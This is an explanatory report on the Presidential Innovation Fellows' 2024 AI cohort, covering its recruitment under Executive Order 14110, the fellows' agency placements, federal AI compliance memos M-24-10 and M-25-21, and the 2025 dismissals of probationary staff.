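# The 2024 AI cohort of the Presidential Innovation Fellows: recruitment, placements and work

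## How the AI cohort was recruited, October 2023 to June 2024

The Presidential Innovation Fellows (PIF) program brings experienced technologists from outside government into US federal agencies as senior advisors, nominally for a year. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the rest of the government, runs the program through its Technology Transformation Services (TTS). On June 17, 2024, GSA announced the program's first class to work only on artificial intelligence, with eleven fellows who would join eight agencies. GSA recruited this AI cohort in response to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

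### The fellowship

In August 2012 the White House picked the program's first 18 fellows from nearly 700 applicants to work on five projects for six months (White House, 2012). One team was to make it easier for small technology companies to sell to the government, and another was to let people download their own health records. GSA took over the program in 2013. By August 2015 the program had recruited 96 fellows, 35 of whom had stayed on in government after their terms, according to the White House's *President Obama Signs Executive Order Making Presidential Innovation Fellows Program Permanent* (2015).

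That order, number 13704, is printed in full under the U.S. Code's *Presidential Innovation Fellows Program* heading because Congress turned most of it into a statute in January 2017. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, but a law requires the head of GSA to continue the fellowship.

Projects come from the agencies. The U.S. Code requires the program's director to consult agency heads about possible projects before selecting fellows, and each agency must ensure that its fellow works closely with senior officials. The Presidential Innovation Fellows office accepted proposals for the AI cohort through an online form until December 15. The form doesn't give the year, but it was probably 2023, given the order's date and the cohort's start in June 2024.

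According to the Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Apply to PIF* page, candidates then went through two rounds of interviews. In the first, program staff asked about skills, leadership and values. They then sent the finalists' résumés to the agencies, and each agency chose whom to interview for its project. Candidates could state a preference for a project but were not promised an interview for it. Program staff settled the selections with the agencies, and GSA's human resources office made the offers. An agency official had usually described a fellow's job before the fellow was chosen, so a project description from the time of the announcement is evidence of what the agency wanted done but only weak evidence of what the fellow went on to do.

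### Who pays, and on what terms fellows serve

The fellows' host agencies pay for them, as Nextgov reported in *White House Makes Presidential Innovation Fellows Program Permanent* (2015). Nine years later, GSA's budget request for fiscal year 2025, *Federal Citizen Services Fund*, still described the fellowship as a reimbursable program that runs on agency fees. GSA is nonetheless the legal employer. It hires the fellows and then details (lends) them to their agencies, according to the Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Common questions* page.

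Fellows earn the salary of grade GS-15, step 1, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. In January 2024 that was $163,964 in Washington. The host agency pays for salary and overhead out of its own budget. GSA's *PIF Agency Engagement Proposal*, a form due from agencies in December 2025, put the total at roughly $380,000 or more a year per fellow. The 2024 fee may have differed, but it was clearly much more than the salary alone.

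GSA posted a separate notice for the AI cohort on USAJOBS, the federal job site, and stated that it was responding to the AI order. The salary listed, $155,700, is below the January 2024 rate, which dates the notice to the last two months of 2023. GSA used direct-hire authority, which allows an agency to skip the usual scoring and ranking of applicants where the government faces a severe shortage of candidates. Veterans' preference did not apply, and GSA could hire any qualified person, including someone who had not answered the notice. It also invited people who had applied to the general fellowship before July 2023 to apply again.

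The jobs were term appointments for 12 to 24 months, with a one-year probationary period "if required". A fellow who started in June 2024 could expect to serve until June 2025, or until June 2026 at the latest if the fellow and agency agreed to extend. Federal employees on probation have much weaker protection against dismissal than those who have completed it.

GSA has also recruited fellows under Schedule A(r), an authority for temporary and fellowship posts outside the competitive civil service. It used this authority in another USAJOBS notice, which is undated but lists the 2024 salary. Under that notice, the first appointment lasted a year and a day, again with a two-year limit, and applicants had to complete a written assessment and a scored interview. The direct-hire notice is the better guide to how GSA hired the eleven fellows because GSA wrote it for the AI recruitment, but it does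 not prove that GSA used direct hire for all of them.

### What Executive Order 14110 asked of the program

Section 10.2 of Biden's order, which the Federal Register (2023) printed on November 1, dealt with AI hiring. The fellowship appears in one paragraph, alongside the US Digital Service (a White House team of senior technologists) and the US Digital Corps (GSA's two-year fellowship for people early in their careers). Biden gave these programs 45 days to draw up plans for "rapid recruitment" and begin carrying them out, as part of a government-wide "AI talent surge". The 45 days ended on December 14, a day before agencies' deadline to propose projects for the AI cohort.

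The order also set up an AI and Technology Talent Task Force to speed up hiring and track it, with a report due in 180 days. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, had 60 days to review whether agencies needed wider direct-hire authority for AI jobs. Biden told agencies to use every suitable hiring authority they had, including Schedule A(r) and direct hire.

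GSA carried out the instruction in section 10.2 by recruiting a separate AI class of fellows, which Biden had not asked for. It probably did so because of timing. The program recruits once a year, and its last general notice had closed in July 2023, so by the end of October GSA was presumably well into choosing the next general class. It finished choosing that class and ran a second recruitment alongside it.

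On March 25, 2024, GSA named a general class of 21 fellows for 14 agencies and promised an AI-only class for the summer (*New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*). It was the first time the program had two classes in one year, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces new Presidential Innovation Fellows focused broadly on tech* (2024). A GSA spokesperson later confirmed to GovCIO Media & Research that the agency had launched the AI recruitment in response to the order (*Presidential Innovation Fellows Tackle Federal AI in New Cohort*, 2024).

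### The task force's hiring figures

Most of the numbers about this recruitment come from one document, the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The task force sent it to Biden on April 26, 2024, a day before it was due and seven weeks before GSA announced the cohort. It has four figures on the fellowship:

- a 604% rise in applicants
- 21 hires between October 30, 2023 and March 31, 2024
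- 13 more hires planned by August 31
- over 2,500 applications in the two weeks after the order

The 604% compares AI applicants with those of "previous cycles or periods". Read literally, it means about seven times as many people, but the task force gave no starting number, so the number of applicants is unclear from the percentage. The percentage may also be too high. In its budget request, GSA reported a "150 percent increase" in Digital Corps applications, from nearly 1,400 to over 2,000. The new figure was roughly 150 percent of the old one, which is an increase of about 50 percent. If the fellowship's percentage contains a similar mistake, applicants rose about sixfold instead of sevenfold, which is still a large increase.

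The AI cohort's acceptance rate cannbe calculated from the 2,500 applications, because that figure covers both the fellowship and the Digital Corps, which was hiring many more people. The ratio of eleven fellows to 2,500 applications, fewer than one in 200, is therefore not the cohort's acceptance rate. The Corps' share cannot be reliably subtracted either. GSA reported that the Corps received over 2,000 applications for its 2024 class, including over 500 for data science and AI-enabling posts. (The task force used "AI-enabling" for roles that matter to the success of AI work but aren't necessarily technical, such as product management, law or recruiting.) Subtracting the 500 leaves about 2,000 applications for the fellowship, while subtracting all 2,000 leaves about 500. Both calculations also mix different periods, because the Corps opened its applications only on November 6, according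 to GSA (2023), halfway through the two weeks covered by the 2,500 figure.

The task force almost certainly counted every 2024 Presidential Innovation Fellow, including the whole general class, as part of the AI surge. The 21 hires it counted by March 31 match the 21 members of the general class, which GSA had announced six days earlier, and its other figures make a coincidence very unlikely. It expected the two GSA programs to hire 114 people in 2024, including 35 "AI-specific" and 51 "AI-enabling" fellows, which together make 86. Its table of AI and AI-enabling hires also adds up to 86, with 34 from the fellowship (the 21 plus the 13) and 52 from the Digital Corps.

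GSA described that class as having a broader technology focus. One member, Nina Daoud, was a user experience strategist going to the Department of Agriculture to work on nutrition programs. Some of her classmates may well have done AI work, and GSA (2024) wrote in a July blog post that the March fellows were "already supporting AI projects". The definition of AI-enabling is loose enough to include most people who build digital services. Still, the 21 is not a count of AI specialists, and the order probably did not bring these people in, since most of them had likely applied before Biden signed it. Without the general class, the three talent programs together would have had only one hire by the end of March.

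The 13 planned hires correspond to the AI cohort, which had 11 members. GSA's announcement does not explain the difference. Two candidates may have declined the job or failed to clear a background check in time (the checks can take months, and placements at the Defense Department or the Office of Management and Budget often need a higher clearance), or agencies may have reduced their requests. The Digital Corps fell short by a similar proportion, with 70 new fellows in August (GSA, 2024) where the task force had expected 80.

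GSA's announcement of the cohort, *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*, stated that TTS would hire "over 100 technologists in 2024, including over 200 fellows", which is impossible. The writer had combined two totals. The task force had projected 114 new hires in 2024 and 214 active fellows across both programs once they had all arrived, with 122 of those fellows in AI or AI-enabling roles. GSA's spokesperson gave the two totals separately to GovCIO Media & Research.

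| | Task force's figure, April 2024 | GSA's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| General class of fellows | 21 | 21 |
| AI cohort | 13 | 11 |
| Digital Corps, 2024 class | 80 | 70 |
| New hires in 2024, both programs | 114 | 102 (sum of the rows above) |
| Active fellows, both programs | 214 | "over 200" in June, "over 150" in July |

The drop in the last row is probably because the task force's projection of 214 counted fellows who were about to leave. The projection included 159 Digital Corps fellows, 79 of them from earlier classes. The Corps had hired only 86 people in its first two classes, and the 38 in the first were finishing their two years that summer.

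### The limits the task force named

Agencies pay for fellows through fees that go into GSA's Federal Citizen Services Fund, and Congress caps the total that GSA may spend from that fund in a year, fees included. The cap could limit the fellowship's growth, because GSA might be unable to take an agency's payment and hire a fellow even when the agency had a project and the money for it. The task force asked Congress to remove the cap. GSA, which had made the same request before, repeated it in its 2025 budget.

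GSA was also short of staff to do the recruiting. Biden's budget for fiscal year 2025 included $2 million for the offices that run the fellowship and the Digital Corps. GSA planned to use the money to add nine staff who would recruit AI fellows, review their applications and place them. The money was not for the fellows' salaries, and it came too late to help with the 2024 cohort, which GSA had chosen before the fiscal year began in October 2024.

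The task force also looked at the conditions new hires would face, surveying 161 federal employees at 36 agencies. More than half thought their organization lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI, and more than half had no generative AI tools at work or did not know of any. About half had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, and about half reported no clear way to request it. The percentages are rough and cannot be applied to any one agency, because the survey averaged only four or five respondents per agency and the task force did not explain how it chose them. They still suggest that in many offices a single senior advisor with a one-year term might spend the first months getting access to data and computing power, leaving less time to build anything.

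## The eleven fellows and their placements, June 2024

GSA named the eleven fellows and their host agencies in its June 2024 announcement but did not say which office each would work in. It said the Energy Department's fellow would work on AI tools for energy permits. It described the other projects only as broad themes, such as access to justice, and did not link them to a fellow or an agency. Government Executive's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024) and FedScoop's *GSA unveils new class of Presidential Innovation Fellows focused exclusively on AI* (2024) covered the announcement but added no office or task for any fellow.

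The table gives each fellow's most likely task. "Stated" means an official of the host agency described the task, and "inferred" means the task is based on one of GSA's themes that fits the agency's work. The backgrounds come from short biographies on the program's website, such as Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Becky White*. The fellows probably supplied these biographies themselves.

| Fellow | Agency and office | Background | Announced task |
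|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Botchkova | Justice, office unknown | Connecting health data across clinics, automating finance operations | Possibly access to justice (inferred) |
| Brian Karfunkel | Justice, office unknown | Data scientist at Pinterest, earlier research at Stanford Law School and New York University | Possibly access to justice (inferred) |
| Rebecca N. White | Justice, office unknown | AI governance at Meta and Google | Possibly access to justice (inferred) |
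| John Cronin | Defense, office unknown | Product manager at a health startup, emergency and flight nurse | None |
| Scott Riffle | Defense, office unknown | Two decades in defense, intelligence, diplomacy and business | None |
| Nandini Nayak | Federal Housing Finance Agency, office unknown | Service design and digital strategy at Hewlett Packard and Accenture | AI in mortgage lending (inferred) |
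| Anjali Patel | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, office unknown | Led a team delivering AI systems at the startup SparkCognition | None |
| James Pavur | State, Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology | Security engineer, Oxford doctorate on satellite security | None |
| Pranava Raparla | Energy, probably the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Product manager at Microsoft, energy-efficient hardware and software | AI tools for siting and permitting (stated) |
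| Arushi Saxena | Office of Management and Budget, office unknown | Trust and safety at the AI startup DynamoFL and at Twitter | None |
| Matthew Versaggi | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, office unknown | Led an AI center at a large health care company, holds machine learning patents | AI in health care (inferred) |

### Backgrounds and host agencies

Justice received three of the eleven fellows, more than any other agency. Two more went to smaller agencies with powers over private companies: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy home loans from lenders. Nearly half the cohort joined agencies that enforce rights or regulate markets. These agencies use AI themselves and also have to deal with its use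 by others, such as employers who screen job applicants with software, so a fellow there could have worked on either problem.

The fellows were all supposed to work on AI, but most were not machine learning specialists. Versaggi came closest, with graduate training in AI and, by his own account, experience in the field since the mid-1980s. Patel had managed the delivery of AI systems to clients. Karfunkel, a data scientist, had worked on advertising and user growth at Pinterest, then developed a statistical method for analyzing product experiments at a startup.

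White and Saxena had both worked on preventing harm at technology companies. White had run programs at Meta to assess the risks of AI systems, and at Google she had contributed to a research paper on auditing algorithms. Saxena had worked in trust and safety, the industry's name for protecting users from abuse and deception. At Twitter she had worked on features and policies to counter misinformation and election interference.

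A GSA spokesperson told GovCIO Media & Research that the fellows' expertise covered product, software, data, design and digital strategy as well as AI. The program's website is a poor guide to who had which skills. Its directory lists Botchkova, Nayak, Raparla and Versaggi under "AI/Machine Learning", though their careers had little in common. It also lists two members of the general class, Jordan Eccles and Michael Conlin, under that label.

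Not all eleven fellows were new to government, although Government Executive described them as coming from private companies and organizations. Pavur had worked in the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists, from January 2022 to April 2023. Riffle had helped turn a trial AI project at a federal intelligence agency into an established program, though his biography does not say whether he was an employee or a contractor. Their experience may have helped them get started, given that many federal employees had told the task force they lacked data and computing power.

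### Matching GSA's themes to the fellows

The match at Energy is the most certain because Raparla was the cohort's only fellow there. Helena Fu, the director of the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said in GSA's announcement that the fellow, whom she did not name, would work on the department's VoltAIc Initiative. The aim was to build AI tools to speed up siting and permitting (choosing places for clean energy projects and getting them approved).

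GSA also listed a project to improve the electric grid with data and AI, and its spokesperson mentioned AI for "the energy and climate crises". Both probably refer to Raparla's placement too. They may be looser descriptions of the same project, since faster permits would help companies build power plants and transmission lines. Or Energy may have had a second task in mind for him, such as analyzing how the grid operates. At Microsoft, Raparla had worked on the performance and energy use of hardware and software, including AI features on new chips, which is not closely related to either task.

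The mortgage lending project was almost certainly meant for Nayak, the only fellow at FHFA, because its description closely matches the agency's earlier wording. GSA's spokesperson said that fellows would study how AI can "drive transparency and increase access in mortgage lending". FHFA (2023) had asked 80 participants in ten teams at a four-day event, the Velocity TechSprint, how digitization could "drive transparency and increase access, fairness, affordability, and sustainability in mortgage lending". FHFA published its analysis of the event in December 2023, probably the month when agencies' proposals for the AI cohort were due. The most likely explanation is that FHFA staff reused the question in their proposal, replacing digitization with AI.

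The theme of access to justice is harder to place. GSA described it as "maximizing AI's potential to increase access to justice while minimizing risk of consumer harm". The two aims probably belong to one project, since they share a phrase. An AI program that answers legal questions, for instance, could help people who cannot afford a lawyer but could also harm them with bad advice. The Justice Department is the obvious host because it had an Office for Access to Justice at the time, but GSA did not say whether the project was for one of the three fellows there or for all of them. "Consumer harm" might also refer to the department's work against companies that defraud or endanger their customers.

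The mention of health care suggests Versaggi's placement at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the largest federal health insurance programs. But the spokesperson's description of using AI to improve "the healthcare system and service delivery" could also fit a project at Defense, which has its own hospitals. Cronin, one of the two fellows there, had been an emergency and critical care nurse and had co-founded a company that used data to influence how doctors prescribe opioids. He may have been placed in the military health system, but there is no direct evidence of this.

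On the most likely reading, GSA's themes cover at most six of the eleven fellows: the three at Justice and one each at Energy, FHFA and the Medicare agency. GSA announced no recognizable task for the other five, at Defense, State, the EEOC and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

### Evidence of the work itself

Of these five, Pavur has published the clearest account of his placement. He writes on his personal website that he served at State from June 2024 to September 2025 as a technical expert and senior advisor. He worked in the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which handled diplomacy over technologies such as AI, and advised US and international leaders on the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. He does not name any agreement, document or meeting he contributed to.

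GSA listed Patel only under the EEOC, but according to Aspen Digital's later biography, *Anjali Patel*, she focused on AI as a fellow and supported both the EEOC and the Justice Department. The biography does not explain how she divided her time or what she did at either agency. The combination makes sense because both agencies enforce federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC investigates complaints and can sue private employers, while Justice can sue state and local governments. If Patel's work at Justice was substantial, four of the eleven fellows spent part of their terms on the department's work.

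Searches by name turn up no talk, agency document or first-person account of the 2024 work of Botchkova or White at Justice, Cronin at Defense, Nayak at FHFA or Saxena at OMB. GSA's announcement and the program's biographies don't describe the assignments of Karfunkel at Justice or Riffle at Defense. These gaps are weak evidence about how much any of them accomplished, since a fellow could have done useful work without publishing anything.

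An undated project description from Justice is not good evidence of where in the department Botchkova, Karfunkel and White worked. In it, Presidential Innovation Fellows advertised for three people, the same number as Justice received from the AI cohort. They would work in the Office of the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official, and report to the chief of staff. But the department wanted help finding the gaps in its old computer systems and planning how to replace or improve them, so the description was probably for an earlier class.

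FHFA held its second TechSprint in July 2024, during Nayak's term. Teams spent two and a half days on how generative AI could make housing finance more transparent and fair, a subject very close to the project that GSA had described a month earlier. Nayak's experience in running product research and service design would have been useful, and she may have helped. But nothing connects her with the event by name, and FHFA must have planned most of it before she arrived.

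It is also unclear which office within OMB Saxena joined. GSA's announcement quoted Dominic Mancini, the deputy administrator of OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews other agencies' draft regulations. Mancini welcomed the fellows in general and did not mention Saxena or a placement in his office, whereas Fu, the other agency official in the announcement, spoke about a fellow for her own department. Saxena may have joined Mancini's office or another one, such as those responsible for federal technology policy. OMB had already issued its rules on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, too early for her to have helped write them as a member of this cohort, though she could have helped agencies apply them.

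### What a "strategic senior advisor" did

GSA called the fellows "strategic senior advisors" who support executives and their teams, but their jobs could vary widely. When the Presidential Innovation Fellows program asked agencies to propose projects for the AI cohort, it listed four kinds of work: building an agency's ability to innovate, solving hard problems in its mission, shaping policy and delivering technology. Agencies could ask for one or more of these. Only delivering technology would normally produce a tool that outsiders could see or use.

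An older request from State gives a better idea of the job. In Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Leveraging data as an asset at the State Department*, which is undated and was not Pavur's assignment, the department wanted a "Senior Advisor" to help set up a Chief Data Office and prepare the department to use AI and machine learning. Much of such a job is persuading officials, deciding who is responsible for which data, and finding money and staff. If the fellow succeeds, the official who runs the new office usually gets the public credit.

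An advisor's contribution to policy is also hard to see. GSA's announcement included a statement from Olivia Zhu, a former fellow who was by then an assistant director at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Zhu said she had helped shape both Biden's AI order and the government's policy on its own use of AI. The order bears Biden's name and OMB issued the policy, so without her statement, a reader of either document would have no reason to connect her with it. Zhu was not part of the AI cohort, and her work should not count toward its results.

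Several host agencies also had reasons to keep a fellow's work private. The Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold much of the internal advice staff give before a decision, which could include a fellow's memo on whether to buy an AI system. Justice and the EEOC usually keep open investigations confidential, and much of the work at Defense is classified. An agency would have had little reason to announce that a fellow had advised against a bad project, even if the advice had saved it a lot of money.

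## Chief AI Officers and use-case inventories, 2024 to 2025

When the fellows arrived, their agencies were already working through new duties for their own use of AI. Shalanda Young, OMB's director, had set out these duties on March 28, 2024, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum better known as M-24-10. GSA announced the cohort almost three months later.

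### What agencies owed under M-24-10

The memo's first deadline, May 27, 2024, gave every agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) to coordinate and promote its use of AI and manage the risks. Young listed 21 duties for the job, including advising the agency's head and maintaining the inventory of AI uses. An agency could choose an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI. At cabinet departments and other large agencies, the CAIO had to be a senior executive or equivalent. Smaller agencies could appoint someone at grade GS-15, the fellows' pay grade.

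By the same date, the large agencies had to convene an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary as chair and the CAIO as vice-chair. FHFA, the EEOC and OMB are outside that group and did not need a board. Both deadlines passed three weeks before GSA announced the cohort. The other main duties fell within the fellows' first year:

- By September 24, 2024, every agency had to publish a compliance plan, or state in writing that it did not use AI covered by the memo and did not expect to.
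- Once a year, each agency had to list its AI uses one by one, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. From 2024, it also had to mark the uses that affected safety or rights and describe their risks.
- By December 1, 2024, agencies had to apply minimum practices to those uses or stop them.
- By March 28, 2025, the large agencies had to publish a strategy for removing barriers to the responsible use of AI.

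The inventory requirement predated Biden's order. Trump had ordered agencies to compile inventories in 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page, FHFA released its first inventory in August 2023, ten months before the cohort existed.

The minimum practices were the most demanding part, and nine of them applied to any use that affected safety or rights. An agency had to write an impact assessment, test the AI in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to monitor the AI, review its risks at least once a year, respond to new risks, train the operators, keep humans responsible for significant decisions and explain the system to the public in plain language. For uses that affected rights, agencies had six more duties, such as checking for discrimination, telling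 people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and letting them opt out in favor of a human where practicable. An agency that could not comply in time could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. Its CAIO could also waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

Defense was exempt from only some of these requirements. It had to publish total figures for its AI uses but did not have to list them individually, and its strategy did not have to describe the most important ones. Like other departments, it had to name a CAIO, convene a board, publish a plan and follow the minimum practices. But the memo did not cover AI in national security systems at any agency, and intelligence agencies, several of which belong to Defense, were exempt from the minimum practices. If Cronin or Riffle worked on an AI tool at Defense, it probably would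 not have a public inventory entry, even if it was an ordinary hospital tool.

Young also left out agencies' regulation of AI used by others. If Nayak studied how lenders should use AI at FHFA, or Patel studied how employers screen applicants with it at the EEOC, M-24-10 did not cover their work.

### Host agencies' officers and plans

FHFA is the only host agency whose compliance plan is known to mention a fellow. The agency named Tracy Stephan as its CAIO in April 2024, more than two months before the cohort's announcement. Stephan had worked in mortgage technology for 25 years and already led the agency's Office of Financial Technology. FHFA had set up an AI steering committee on March 27, the day before Young issued the memo.

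Stephan's *FHFA Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) mentions the fellow once, without giving a name. Stephan wrote that she had met with other agencies' AI officials and that "FHFA's Presidential Innovation Fellow" had also engaged with other fellows in the AI cohort through GSA. This was almost certainly Nayak, the only cohort member at FHFA. The plan is direct evidence that she was working there by September 2024 and that the cohort kept in touch, but it doesn't describe her job.

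Under Stephan's plan for the inventory, steering committee members would ask their divisions about AI uses, and the Office of Financial Technology would collect and check the answers. That office also ran the agency's TechSprints, so Nayak may have worked in or with it and could have helped with the inventory, but Stephan did not mention her in that part of the plan. FHFA reported no AI uses that affected safety or rights, so it had much less compliance work than a law enforcement department. It released its 2024 inventory on December 16.

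Attorney General Merrick Garland chose Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist at Princeton, as the Justice Department's chief AI officer and head of its new Emerging Technology Board, according to the department. The board had members from 20 parts of the department, including the FBI, the Bureau of Prisons and the Office for Access to Justice. The department's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (October 2024) described a new process for assessing AI's impact and a new program for testing it in real settings. Officials hoped to finish both in 2025 for every use affecting rights or safety, but expected to need extensions.

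The department also had a new team of "technologists and other professionals" under Mayer. Botchkova, Karfunkel and White would have fitted in well, particularly White, who had assessed the risks of AI systems at Meta. But Justice's plan does not mention them or the fellowship. Energy's and Defense's 2024 plans do not mention the fellowship either.

### Energy's review of PolicyAI

Energy applied M-24-10 in its review of PolicyAI (later called PermitAI), a project that a fellow may have joined. Energy had said it would assign its fellow to the VoltAIc Initiative, and PolicyAI was the initiative's main project. Keith Benes, a senior advisor in the department's Office of Policy, described the review in slides dated December 9, 2024 (*Enhancing NEPA Practice with AI*). NEPA, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects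 before approving them.

Benes reported that Energy's AI governance team had reviewed PolicyAI under M-24-10 and found that it was "NOT rights-and-safety-impacting". Benes almost certainly meant that PolicyAI affected neither rights nor safety, although the phrase could literally mean that it affected only one of them.

To reach that finding, an agency had to compare the AI with two definitions. AI affects rights if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person's or organization's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. AI affects safety if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Young also listed purposes that agencies had to presume risky, including the control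 of "industrial emissions and environmental impacts". Only the CAIO could decide that a use on these lists was not risky. Benes credited the governance team and did not mention the CAIO, so Energy probably judged that PolicyAI was not on the lists.

Significant environmental damage is one of the harms in the safety definition, and environmental reviews exist to help prevent it, so PolicyAI's result was not obvious in advance. Benes did not give the team's reasoning for the result, but he explained how the project limited its risks. It used only public documents, its models did not incorporate users' queries, and it gave priority to stages where several people would check the output before anyone made a decision. The human checks are most relevant to the "principal basis" test, because an official who approves a power line after specialists have written a review and the public has commented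 on it is not relying mainly on a search tool. The other two measures mostly reduce the chance of leaking confidential information, which is a separate problem.

The finding is convincing for searching old documents but somewhat less so for handling public comments. Benes showed a workflow in which AI would sort comments by topic and help summarize them before specialists drafted replies. An AI summary that left out a serious objection could change the outcome without being the principal basis for it.

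Because of the finding, Energy did not have to apply the minimum practices to PolicyAI by December 1, 2024, or seek a waiver or an extension. The department still had to list PolicyAI in its inventory unless an exception applied, such as the one for research. An agency could reach such a finding without testing the tools, so the finding was not evidence that they were accurate or useful. Benes wrote that the project team would update the reviews as it defined new features, so the finding was provisional.

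Benes did not mention Raparla, and no known source says that he took part in the review. If he did, he probably explained the tools to the governance team as a member of the project team.

### Compliance work or separate projects?

The fellows may have helped new, thinly staffed AI offices with compliance, or they may have worked on separate projects while permanent staff handled it. The Department of Justice acknowledged that a lack of resources and limits on its hiring authority were holding back its AI workforce. Its fellows arrived about three months before the compliance plan was due and less than six months before the minimum practices took effect. At FHFA, Stephan was still developing a process for collecting AI uses in September 2024, so an experienced service designer like Nayak could have been useful.

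The evidence that fellows worked on separate projects is more specific. GSA's themes for the cohort, such as energy permits and mortgage lending, were mostly about agencies' missions. Stephan's plan assigned the inventory to permanent bodies and mentioned the fellow only for her contact with other fellows. M-24-10 barred CAIOs from delegating decisions on waivers and on whether a presumed risk was real, so a fellow could have drafted the analysis for these decisions but not made them.

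Most of the fellows therefore more likely worked on separate projects, clearly so in Raparla's case. Justice is the most plausible exception because it had three fellows, a new technology team and a large backlog. Saxena's placement at OMB, which oversaw every agency's compliance, might be another. Compliance plans describe procedures and rarely name anyone below the CAIO, so the fellows' absence from them is only weak evidence that they did not help.

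### What M-25-21 kept and changed

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he did not address what agencies had already done under it, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. OMB memo M-24-10 stayed in force until April 3, when OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

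Vought kept the CAIOs, governance boards, compliance plans and yearly inventories, and Defense remained exempt from listing its uses individually. He had little choice about the plans and inventories, which are based on laws passed in 2020 and 2022, but more freedom to drop the CAIO requirement, which came from Biden's order. He mainly changed the CAIO's job and the rules for risky uses.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
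|---|---|---|
| Duties listed for the CAIO | 21 | 10 |
| Lowest grade for a CAIO at a smaller agency | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| Categories of risky use | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Minimum practices | 9, plus 6 for uses affecting rights | 7 |
| Deadline for the practices | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Relief from the practices | Waivers, extensions of up to a year | Waivers, exemption for small, short pilots |
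| Who may decide that a presumed risk does not apply | The CAIO | An appropriate official, who must notify the CAIO |

Agencies still had to test high-impact AI, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. They no longer had a general duty to let people opt out or to tell them when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Vought also dropped the separate requirement to measure whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, but impact assessments still had to cover plans to prevent unlawful discrimination.

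PolicyAI would probably have passed the new test more easily. Vought kept the phrase "principal basis" but removed the environment from the list of things a high-impact use might harm.

The change of categories makes the 2024 and 2025 inventories harder to compare. An agency could report fewer high-impact uses in 2025 than safety-impacting and rights-impacting uses in 2024 without having stopped any of them. Its total number of reported uses could also rise because it became better at finding the AI it already had, even if it adopted no more.

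OMB issued M-25-21 nearly ten months into the cohort's term. The new compliance plans were due on September 30, 2025, after a one-year appointment would have ended. FHFA published its plan that day, and the Department of Energy (2025) followed on October 1. In *FHFA Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), Stephan, still the CAIO, reported no high-impact uses. She repeated the earlier plan's description of her meetings with other agencies almost word for word but left out the line about the fellow.

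## Dismissals, continued projects and a new class, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, about seven months into the cohort's term. This removed the legal basis for the AI talent surge, but the fellowship, which has its own statute, continued. A separate drive against recent hires threatened the fellows more. Also on January 20, the Office of Personnel Management told agencies to collect the names of employees on probation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to cut at least 100 employees, feds inside the agency say* (2025).

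### The February 2025 dismissals

On February 12, 2025, supervisors in TTS began telling employees that they would lose their jobs. Several employees told Nextgov/FCW they estimated that GSA was dismissing at least 100 technology staff, all of them on probation or new to their positions. Two said they saw no pattern in who was chosen, and several said supervisors had no say in the decisions. The cuts affected a "significant number" of people in TTS's fellowship programs, including the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps.

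NPR (2025) reported that GSA gave some employees a final chance that day to take the government's deferred resignation offer, which gave people several more months of pay if they agreed to resign. So a fellow who left GSA around this time may have resigned under pressure.

WIRED also reported in February that the administration's dismissals of probationary and short-term workers included innovation fellows. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* later cited that report, but neither article gives a number for the AI cohort. All eleven AI fellows were probably vulnerable, since GSA's hiring notice had allowed for a year of probation and they had served about eight months. But the 21 members of the general class had also served less than a year, and the Digital Corps was much larger than both classes combined.

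GSA could dismiss a fellow whom the host agency wanted to keep, because GSA was the legal employer. Doing so would have saved GSA little money, since the host agencies paid for the fellows. A GSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the agency was following the personnel office's instructions on probationary staff.

GSA then closed 18F, TTS's consulting unit, which built digital services with other agencies. Thomas Shedd, the new director of TTS, announced the closure by email around 1 a.m. on Saturday, March 1, according to FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch*. Shedd called the unit "non-critical" and cited guidance to cut nonessential consulting. The same reasoning could have applied to the fellowship, which also provides paid advice to other agencies, but GSA told FedScoop it had not cut any other TTS program. The law requiring GSA to continue the fellowship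 may have protected it.

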